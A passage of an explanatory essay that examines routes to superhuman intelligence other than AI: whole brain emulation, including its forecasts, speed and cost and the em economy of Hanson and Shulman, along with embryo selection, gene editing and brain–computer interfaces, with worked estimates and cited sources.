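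The most promising technique is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels, add chemicals that prevent ice from forming, and store the brain at about −135 °C. The Brain Preservation Foundation, led by Kenneth Hayworth, awarded prizes for preserving a rabbit's brain this way in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Electron microscope images showed synapses well preserved throughout the samples.

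In the laboratory, technicians can begin the procedure while the animal is under anaesthetic. A person who dies in hospital may go without blood flow for minutes or hours. In that time, brain cells deteriorate and small blood vessels can become blocked, so the fixative may not reach every region. Ordinary cryonics, which freezes or vitrifies people without first fixing the brain, can also shrink the tissue and make its wiring hard to trace.

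Good images of synapses are strong evidence that the wiring has survived, but weaker evidence that the memories have. If memories depend only on which neurons connect and on the sizes of their synapses, a well-preserved brain probably still contains them. If they also depend on the exact states of proteins, the fixative may have altered some of the necessary information. The most convincing test would be to read a memory from a preserved brain, which nobody has done yet.

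### Forecasts for emulation and for AI

Nobody can extrapolate the date of the first human emulation from a trend, since no animal has yet been emulated. The main forecasts use different methods and often predict different things:

| Source | What it predicts | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Human emulation, if level 5 is enough | Before mid-century | Hardware trends |
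| Allen Institute | Human emulation | Probably a few decades after 2026 | Scientists' judgement |
| Caviola and Saad | Any computer system with subjective experience | 50% by 2050 | Survey of 67 experts |
| Sarma and colleagues | Human-level AI | Mostly the 2030s or 2040s | Review of markets, models and surveys |

In May 2026 an Allen Institute article reported that scientists expect to emulate a whole fruit fly or larval zebrafish brain within three to eight years, and a human brain in a few decades. The article describes a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Anton Arkhipov of the institute helped write, so it isn't independent evidence for these timelines. The article also says that emulating a human brain would require an unprecedented financial commitment, which nobody has offered.

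Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed experts about "digital minds", meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience, rather than about brain emulation specifically. The median participant gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems built with machine learning. This suggests that they expect brain simulations to come later. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

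*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviewed the main forecasts for AI. Some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing mostly pointed to the 2030s. The slowest of the main estimates came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, and Sarma and colleagues note that changing a question's wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

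On any of the faster forecasts, AGI would arrive decades before the first emulated person. Only the slow forecasts leave much chance of the two arriving close together, because "a few decades" after 2026 could mean the late 2040s. Slow AI progress might also delay emulation, since connectomics depends on AI to trace neurons. Much more funding could speed emulation up. The field is so small that a project with even a small fraction of the AI industry's budget could progress much faster than researchers have so far.

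### What could advanced AI speed up?

If AGI comes first, the date of emulation will depend heavily on how much AGI can help. AGI could take over nearly all the tracing and proofreading, design better experiments and microscopes, fit models to data and control laboratory robots, but collecting the data would still take physical work.

More equipment would speed up some of this work. If 16,000 fast light-sheet microscopes could image a human brain in a year, about 190,000 could do it in a month. Someone would have to build them, supply the chemicals and find room for 20 million pieces of swollen tissue. More microscopes would not shorten the chemical treatment, which would take days for each batch.

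Discovering the update rules could take longer. Scientists might grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them and measure how they change. The cells take one to three months to mature, and extra money would buy more cells but not make them grow faster. Using AI to simulate the molecules in a synapse might partly avoid this delay, though such simulations are currently much more expensive than experiments.

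The next step would be to try the whole process on mice. Eighty of the same microscopes could image a mouse's brain in a month, but testing the emulation would take longer. To check that an emulated mouse learned and forgot normally over several months, researchers would need to observe living mice for just as long.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, because the mouse emulation needs update rules and a sensible team would not scan a person until the mouse emulation worked. Even with AGI and a budget of many billions of dollars, a year from start to finish would be fast. If the mouse emulation failed because the scan had missed an important molecule, the team would have to change the staining, scan another mouse and test again.

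A superintelligence might invent a better scanner, perhaps one that left the brain intact. Such a scanner would still have to get petabytes of detail out of living tissue, which scatters light and is damaged by radiation, and no known method comes close.

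## Would emulated people become superintelligent?

An accurate emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary intelligence. Engineers might take it beyond the human range by running it faster than a brain, making many copies of it, or editing it. These methods could produce what Bostrom calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence, respectively. The case for copying is the strongest, although at 2026 prices an hour of an emulation's time would cost hundreds of times as much as an hour of a skilled person's.

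### Hanson's emulation economy

The economist Robin Hanson asked in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) what would happen if people could copy brains before they could build human-level AI. He compared uploading to porting software to a new kind of computer, which people can often do without understanding how the software works. Each copy would start work with all the original's skills.

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether copies of her exist, but she agrees to a new one if she thinks it would find its life worth living. An investor lends the copy the price of its hardware, and it repays the loan from its wages. If lawyers earn $100 an hour and the hardware costs $10 an hour, each new copy can repay its loan, so investors fund more of them, and the extra lawyers push the wage down towards $10. This would happen even if most uploads refused to be copied, because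 a few willing ones are enough. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one woman.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson calls emulated people "ems" and estimates how far their wages would fall. Once about 1,000 people have become ems and engineers know about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects nearly all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware. Most of the work would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, whom he compares to heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The typical em would therefore be much more capable than the typical human, but no more capable than the best humans.

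Bryan Caplan, another economist, suggested on Econlib that the people copied most would be the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, many of Hanson's predictions about em society are doubtful, because Hanson bases them on how ordinary people behave. The argument about wages would still hold, since such people would accept low pay even more readily.

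Hanson also expects the economy to grow much faster. In a standard economic formula, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* (such as machines and buildings) and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>0.3</sup> × *L*<sup>0.7</sup>.

The exponents are typical values. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, because there are too few people to use the extra machines. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains that ems would remove this limit because factories could make the hardware for new workers as quickly as they make machines. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, so growth need not slow down until land, energy or raw materials run short.

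Hanson estimates that such an economy would double every few weeks or every month. He bases this partly on how quickly factories could reproduce their own equipment and partly on history. By his figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The two transitions sped growth up by factors of 250 and 67, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks. However, two transitions are weak evidence of a trend, and a modern chip factory takes years to build. The claim that copyable workers would speed up growth is much better supported than any particular doubling time.

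The scenario depends on ems being cheaper than both people and any other way of doing the same work. Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. Most current forecasts have human-level AI arriving before ems. If they are right, his reasoning about copyable labour would apply to AI first.

### Shulman's groups of copies

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies could gain a further advantage by forming "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He thought some people would accept such sacrifice. A soldier willing to die for her country once might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her life.

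The group can always work at its best by saving an emulation's state when she is rested and alert, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Suppose an ordinary emulation works 12 hours a day at 70% of her peak. She does the equivalent of 8.4 peak hours, while a series of fresh copies on the same hardware does 24, almost three times as much. Shulman thought the method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The engineering looks feasible, since servers could keep the saved state in ordinary memory beside the GPUs and reload it in seconds.

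The group could also experiment on itself. It might teach a skill to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the copy that learned best, and use her as the starting point for the next round. Thoroughly testing a saved copy would show whether her motives were trustworthy, and resetting later copies to that saved state would keep their motives from drifting.

Shulman expected competition to lead superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a slightly more productive group can outbid everyone else for computers, and emulations who refuse deletion can no longer afford to run. He thought this dominance would bring political as well as economic dangers.

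In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain and that coordination needs them less than Shulman thought. Teams and firms usually hold together much better than nations. If every task starts from one central version, the group also loses much of what specialists learn, because nobody may know how to merge their experience into a single mind. Ordinary contracts would provide many of the same benefits. For example, a person could agree before being copied that the copy would stop when the job was done or when she ran out of money.

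Hanson accepts much of the mechanism. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that temporary copies, which he calls "spurs", would do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. He and Shulman disagree mainly about how large the groups would become. Shulman makes a good case that teams of copies would work unusually well together, but a much weaker one that a single group would outcompete everyone. Hanson also pointed out in 1994 that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well at creative work.

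### How fast could an emulation run?

Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that his best estimate of a typical emulation's speed was about 1,000 times human speed. He reasons that the brain does many things in parallel, so adding processors should make an emulation faster. He expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to the speed.

A computer runs a brain model in steps. The detailed model with five compartments per neuron takes 10,000 steps for each second of brain time, so each step covers 100 microseconds. The computer must finish each step within that time to run at human speed, or within 20 microseconds to run five times as fast.

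Suppose that the emulation runs on 20,000 H100s, which assumes that engineers can delete at least half of its synapses. The time to calculate one step is then:

1. Each GPU handles 86 billion ÷ 20,000 = 4.3 million neurons.
2. Each neuron needs about 350 operations per step, so each GPU must do about 1.5 billion.
3. At 67 trillion operations per second, this takes 22 microseconds. Using less precise numbers roughly doubles the GPU's speed and cuts the time to 11.

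The GPUs must also send each other data on which neurons have fired. A message and its reply take at least about a microsecond between nearby servers, and longer across a large, busy cluster.

| Speed | Time for each step | Left after calculating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | None |
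| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | None |

This machine could therefore reach at most about five times human speed. More GPUs would shorten the calculation, but they would cost more and would not shorten the network delay.

Even five times human speed is probably too optimistic, because the GPUs also have to read and update the synapses in memory. With half the synapses deleted and each neuron spiking once per second, this work alone would take 6,000 to 18,000 GPUs at human speed, so 20,000 GPUs could reach only about 1.1 to 3.3 times human speed. Even with much simpler neurons, the Digital Twin Brain ran far slower than real time.

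At 1,000 times human speed, light would travel only 30 metres during a step, so GPUs spread across a large building could not exchange messages at every step. But signals between distant parts of a brain take a millisecond or more to arrive, so distant chips could exchange spikes less often without changing the result. If they did so once per millisecond of brain time, light could travel 300 metres between exchanges. Hanson's speed may therefore be physically possible, but it would require compact, purpose-built hardware that calculates hundreds of times faster than this cluster.

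Faster thinking would also help less with some jobs than with others. A mathematician running at five times human speed could do a year's thinking in about ten weeks, while a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. Hanson expected early uploads to gain little from high speeds while most of their colleagues were human. He thinks ems would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a century in about five weeks.

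### The price of an hour's work

At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. Rents have risen since the start of 2026, by 35% for H100s as of October, according to a figure from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74, at which the total would be about $55,000 an hour. The table uses the $2 rent and takes its figures for people and AI agents from Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, written in December 2025.

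| Who does the work | Cost of one hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| AI agents on the task lengths that suit them best | $0.40–$40 |
| OpenAI's o3 on the longest tasks it could manage | $350 |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 |

An emulated engineer would therefore cost 67 to 333 times as much as a human one. Even o3, at $350, costs less than a twentieth of the lowest price for the emulation.

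The comparison with AI is rough. Ord counts an hour as the amount of work a person would do in that time, and agents fail about half of the tasks at the limit of their ability. METR, which measured the agents, adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these tasks are closer to what a new hire could do than to an experienced professional's daily work. An emulation of an experienced professional would already know the job. Ord worries that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Neither trend is likely to close such a large gap soon.

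In *Expenditure horizon* (2026), METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated, very roughly, that people needed $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is about 16 hours' work at $150 an hour. An emulation of one of the contestants would need the same 16 hours of experience, which would cost between $128,000 and $640,000. METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 on the task, which would buy 15 to 75 minutes of the emulation's work.

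### What would make emulations cheaper?

Simulating simpler neurons would improve speed more than price, because point neurons need much less arithmetic but the GPUs would still have to store just as many synapses. In a 1994 paper, Hanson assumed that a brain model might need only 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory, which is less than one byte per synapse. Storing that much would take about 1,600 H100s and cost $3,100 an hour. But if a faithful emulation has to include proteins, no existing computer could run it.

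Specialized hardware looks more promising. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains, and an H100 is expensive for its 80 gigabytes of memory. A chip designed for emulation could have more memory and less arithmetic capacity. The price of running an emulation at human speed would have to fall 333-fold to match an engineer's pay. This would take about 16 years if computing became ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, the pace Sandberg and Bostrom assume for their cautious dates.

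That would be the early 2040s, possibly before anyone can emulate a person. The high price in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against Hanson's claim that ems would eventually undercut human workers. It is stronger evidence that AI would undercut ems, because cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too.

Distillation might cut the cost further. Engineers would run the emulation in many situations, record what it did, and train a smaller neural network to do the same. If the smaller network needed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and little memory, it could run on about 15 H100s for $30 an hour, much less than an engineer's pay. Nobody knows whether this much compression is possible.

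Replacing an emulation with trained networks would probably work best if the brain divided neatly into regions, because engineers could then train a replacement for each region on that region's spikes. Spikes contain far more information than the person's speech and movements. Copying a few seconds of behaviour this way seems much easier than copying how someone's beliefs change over a year. Running the original emulation through a year of experience would cost $70 million to $350 million, and one year might not provide enough training data. A network trained only on the person's behaviour would be a simulation of her, not an emulation.

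### Editing a mind

Engineers could port a mind without knowing what its billions of parts do together, but they would need to know this to improve it on purpose. A small local change can have wide effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories by making one type of receptor respond more strongly to its usual neurotransmitter. An engineer who strengthened a million synapses to improve someone's reasoning would have little idea what else would change.

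For this reason Hanson limits ems to a modest set of "tweaks". Engineers might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, or reduce an em's interest in art, sex or parenting. Such changes could make an em a better worker, but they fall far short of creating a new kind of intellect.

Shulman's answer is that the group would use trial and error. It would make many copies, alter each one in ways that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and keep whichever performed best. He expected most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill. These experiments would be much easier on emulations than on people, because engineers could change any synapse exactly, undo the change, and repeat the test from the same starting point.

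Making more copies brings diminishing returns. If the effects of random edits follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million will be 4.9. A thousand times as many copies therefore brings only about 50% more improvement over the mean, which is itself probably below the level of the unedited person. Several smaller rounds would usually work better than one large one, if the successful edits can be combined.

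The tests would also have to be long, because an edit that raises a puzzle score in an hour might damage memory or character over months. Giving 1,000 copies one month of experience each would cost between $6 billion and $29 billion per round. Trial and error might still find safe ways to reduce fatigue, improve concentration or speed up learning, which would be valuable in a worker who could then be copied. There is no evidence yet that trial and error could produce a mind far better than any human's.

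### Why copying has the strongest case

Copying needs no further breakthrough once a single emulation works, because the emulation is already stored as data. Running one a few times faster than a brain is plausible, but running it 1,000 times faster would take hardware that nobody has built. Editing is the most speculative, because it depends on a much deeper understanding of the brain or a very large search.

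The cost of hardware still limits copying. At $30,000 per GPU, a thousand emulations would need about $600 billion of hardware and might together resemble a very good research institute. A million would need $600 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. A collective superintelligence made of emulated people would therefore require much cheaper hardware or successful distillation. If one were built, many of its members could work on neuroscience, which might make editing practical sooner than human researchers could alone.

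## How far can genes and brain implants raise human intelligence?

Choosing the best of ten embryos using the genetic predictors in published research would raise a child's expected IQ by only about three or four points. Much larger gains would need techniques that nobody has made work in people, and the children would then take 25 years or more to grow up and train. Brain implants have helped paralysed people to speak and use computers again, but there is no good evidence that they make anyone think better.

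### Choosing among ten embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place one or more of the embryos in the womb. Before they choose, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score. This score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, each with a small effect. Researchers build these scores by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. IQ tests are scaled to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points.

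The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing at random, is

*gain* = *E*(*n*) × *S*.

Here *E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. *S* is the spread of predicted scores among siblings, in IQ points:

*S* = 15 × *r* / √2,

where *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The √2 is there because the genetic variation among siblings is only half of the variation in the whole population.

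Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. For ten embryos, the calculation is:

1. *r* = √0.043 = 0.207.
2. *S* = 15 × 0.207 / 1.414 = 2.2 points.
3. *gain* = 1.54 × 2.2 = 3.4 points.

They also simulated embryos by randomly pairing genomes from 919 young Greek men, and got a gain of about 3 points. A typical IVF cycle produces only about five usable embryos, which would reduce the gain to about 2.5.

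### Why Shulman and Bostrom expected more

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published a table with much larger gains. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their figures, they expected a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings. The arithmetic is the same as above (1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5), but a spread of 7.5 requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, about twelve times as much as the 2019 score explains. Karavani and colleagues point out that Shulman and Bostrom assumed a predictor would capture all of the variation that comes from genes.

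Estimates differ on how accurate a real genetic predictor could become. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, estimates in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common genetic variants could explain at least 33% of the variation in current test scores. A blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a large study of siblings to set an upper limit of 14%. It puts the accuracy of an existing predictor at 4.9%.

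| Source of the assumption | Variation explained | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.2 points | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Limit from the sibling study | 14% | 4.0 points | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Branwen's limit | 33% | 6.1 points | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 7.5 points | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The sibling figure is more relevant to parents because they are choosing between siblings. Among unrelated people, a score partly reflects differences in upbringing, because parents who pass on particular variants also tend to provide particular kinds of home. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between them. But large genetic studies often use short, unreliable intelligence tests, which makes the limit look lower than it is. Karavani and colleagues cite a study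 suggesting that more than half of the genetic variation comes from rare variants that existing scores miss, so sequencing whole genomes from many millions of people could eventually raise the limit also.

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, the best of 100 embryos would gain 18.8 IQ points and the best of 1,000 would gain 24.3, about twice as much as the best of ten.

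### What parents would actually get

These are average gains, and a single child could differ greatly from the prediction. Karavani and colleagues consider a generous case in which a future score explains 15% of the variation and the parents are average. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% chance of scoring between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

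They also tested the idea on height, which genes predict much better, in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families. In five others, that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

Some of the gain would be lost before birth, because the embryo with the best score may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients and found average gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points with a predictor from 2016. Parents who also selected against disease would gain less intelligence. If they gave equal weight to four unrelated traits, each would improve half as much as if they selected for it alone. Selecting for IQ would also slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because some of the same variants contribute to all three. The scores also work poorly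 for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants.

Small average gains could still matter in a large population. If the spread of IQ stayed the same, a gain of 3.4 points would roughly double the proportion of children from selected embryos who scored above 145. But Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF. If these children made up a tenth of all children, the total number of people above 145 would rise by about 10%.

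### Many generations in a dish

Shulman suggested a more powerful method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference article. It would repeat the selection over several generations without anyone being born in between:

1. Technicians score a group of embryos and keep the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
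3. They combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until large genetic changes have accumulated, then implant an embryo.

In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom gave upper limits of 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and 130 points for ten rounds. Those limits depend on the same near-perfect predictor. With a predictor at the 14% limit from the sibling study, each round would add about 6 points, so ten rounds would add about 60. With the 2019 score, ten rounds would add 34.

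Even these totals are probably too high. Each round of selection uses up some of the useful variation among the donors. Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers that tend to sit near the variants that affect the brain. Every new generation shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants, so the score would become less accurate as selection went on. The score is also based on people within the normal range, so nobody knows what would happen to someone with a score far outside it. Intensive breeding for production has given dairy cows and chickens serious health problems.

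The main technical obstacle to iterated selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have made mouse eggs and sperm this way and produced healthy pups. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 egg-like cells from human skin cells by a different method. After fertilisation, about 9% developed for six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection would need nearly flawless cells in every generation.

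Parents might not want the result either. To avoid inbreeding, technicians would have to start with many donors, so a couple's child might have little of their DNA. Branwen estimates that developing the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, and thinks the method may not be feasible for decades.

A simpler use of the same technology would be to make hundreds of eggs for one couple and select among the resulting embryos once. Choosing the best of 100 embryos would add about 10 IQ points at the 14% limit, and all of the child's genes would come from the couple.

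### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing could in principle add useful variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children, after changing a single gene to try to protect them from HIV. Raising intelligence this way would be much harder, because it is influenced by thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect.

Gene editing also requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence and which are only markers. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 edits, and each edit to a causal variant adds 0.2 IQ points. The child gains 20 points if all 100 variants are causal, but only 4 if 80 of them are markers, and those 80 edits still carry risks. This problem does not affect embryo selection in the same way, because an embryo that carries a marker usually also carries the causal variant near it.

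Editing tools sometimes change the wrong part of the genome or damage the cell. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 37% chance of avoiding such harm. Branwen judged that existing methods could not safely make more than a few edits. Building a whole genome from chemicals would avoid repeated edits, but he estimated that it would cost up to $1 billion and take more than 15 years to develop.

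With all of these methods, developers then have to wait for a child to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate in about 2054. If making eggs from stem cells became reliable in 2036, and six rounds of iterated selection took three years, the first children would be born around 2040 and begin research careers in the mid-2060s. Checking whether the first children were healthy before making more would take longer still. On most forecasts, human-level AI would exist well before then.

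### What companies offered in 2025 and 2026

Selection for intelligence is already on sale in the United States, which does not regulate the purposes for which parents test embryos. Four companies attracted most of the attention:

| Company | Reported price | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Heliospect | Up to $50,000 for 100 embryos | IQ prediction, with a gain of more than 6 points from ten embryos |
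| Herasight | Up to $50,000 | IQ and disease prediction |
| Nucleus | $5,999 for up to 20 embryos | Scores for diseases and other traits, including IQ |
| Orchid | $2,500 per embryo | Whole-genome screening for disease, with no IQ prediction |

Heliospect's claim became public in October 2024, when The Guardian reported on undercover recordings of its sales calls. A reader commented at Aporia that Herasight's online calculator gave about 7 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that the chosen embryo always implants, but this is weak evidence of what the company promises. The formula implies that a gain of 6 points needs a score that explains about 14% of the variation, which is the sibling study's limit, and that a gain of 7 needs about 18%. Better tests and better data might make such scores possible. Parents should still ask for independent results from siblings, and expect less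 than the advertised gain once IVF losses are included.

Medical opinion is much less favourable. In late 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinical use. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, also advises against choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone, partly because its long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Shai Carmi, a senior researcher on the 2019 paper, was more hopeful about the long term. He said in the Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* that larger gains might be possible in about 20 years, particularly for IQ.

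British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients had got around this by asking their clinics for the embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States. Critics accuse the embryo-screening industry of eugenics.

Two American start-ups want to edit embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that its backers included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by Cathy Tie, announced similar plans the same year. Both companies said they wanted to prevent inherited disease, and neither offered to raise intelligence. They could not legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration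 from considering trials that would do so. In May 2025 three international organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing that children could inherit.

### What implants can do for patients

Most patients who test brain–computer interfaces have lost the use of their limbs or their speech. They try to move a hand or say a word, and electrodes record spikes from the parts of the brain that normally control the muscles. Software learns which patterns of spikes go with which attempted movements, then moves a cursor or prints text.

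The table compares some published results with what healthy people do. Its figures are based on five letters per word and one bit of information per letter, which is roughly what a letter of English carries because the text is so predictable in context.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | About 160 | 13 |
| Typing by ordinary computer users | About 52 | 4 |
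| Implant decoding attempted handwriting, Stanford, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62, with 24% of words wrong | 5, before errors |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, UC Davis, 2024 | About 32, with 2.5% of words wrong | 3 |

These are very large improvements for someone who cannot speak or type, though a healthy person would usually do better by talking. Speech implants may get much faster, but they still rely on the patient trying to say the words, at roughly the pace of speech.

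Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, measures cursor control with a game in which the user clicks the highlighted square in a grid. If the grid has *N* squares, each correct click counts as log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) bits, and each mistake cancels a correct click. With 900 squares, a correct click counts as 9.8 bits. The company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in 2024, which would be about 49 correct clicks per minute on a grid that size. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse.

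Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) reports that the company's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. Recording from all of them produces about 200 million bits per second, but *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) explains that the wireless link can send only about 1 million. Neuralink once challenged engineers to compress the recordings 200-fold without losing any data. Later analysis found that random electrical noise limits such compression to less than tenfold, so the implant has to discard some of the data and send the rest.

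Even so, the link carries about 100,000 times as many bits as a user like Arbaugh expresses by moving a cursor. The extra data helps software infer what the user intends, but it has not proportionally increased how much the user can express.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound to reach many more neurons without pushing electrodes into the brain. The announcement described a long research programme and gave no measurements from patients.

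### Could people merge with AI?

Musk's argument for merging with AI starts from how slowly people type and speak. A person using an AI system types a few words a second at most, while the system can process whole books in moments. He expects that if an implant made the connection fast enough, the AI would stop feeling like a separate tool and become another layer of the person's mind, so people could keep up as AI improved. Altman wrote in 2017 that some kind of merger was probably the best outcome for humanity.

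In his 2014 book, Bostrom doubted that brain implants would raise human intelligence much. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to the book, gives his main reasons. Implants carry serious medical risks, while eyes, ears and hands already work well without surgery. The brain is probably limited by how quickly it can make sense of information, so delivering information faster would not help much. People also could not simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

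Zheng and Meister (2024) later quantified his point about speed in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated that people's behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. The first figure is an average across activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. A typist who produces 120 words a minute types ten letters a second, at about one bit each. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains the second figure. One eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each can send about 270 bits per second, which gives 1.6 billion in total.

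Markus Meister told Scientific American that a brain link would not let Musk communicate with a computer any faster than a telephone does. Sending information from computer to person faces a similar problem, since screens can already display text far faster than anyone can read it.

The estimate of 10 bits per second is rough. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study of 17 languages in which speech carried about 39 bits per second. That study judged how predictable each syllable was from the one before it, but listeners also use the rest of the sentence and what they know of the speaker, which makes speech more predictable and lowers the number of bits. Matt Angle runs the implant company Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in fast implants, but he accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception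 and behaviour are consistently below 50 bits per second. Tens of bits per second is still tiny compared with the millions that an implant can transmit.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought, while the unconscious control of movement handles much more information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions each second about which face to turn, but every turn requires the brain to coordinate many muscles and correct their movements by touch. Better access to the signals that control movement could make a robotic arm much more graceful without speeding up the solver's decisions.

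Jiang also considers whether the brain has a faster stream of plans and ideas that never reaches the mouth or hands. Nobody has measured one, but existing experiments cannot rule it out, because they all measure what people do with their bodies. Even if such a stream exists, an implant would have to separate what the user wants to say from words she is silently reading, imagining or holding back. If she has to confirm each message, her decisions again limit how fast she can communicate.

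Transferring skills into the brain looks harder still. A pianist's skill depends on the shape of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not give that person the skill. Brain stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still need to practise.

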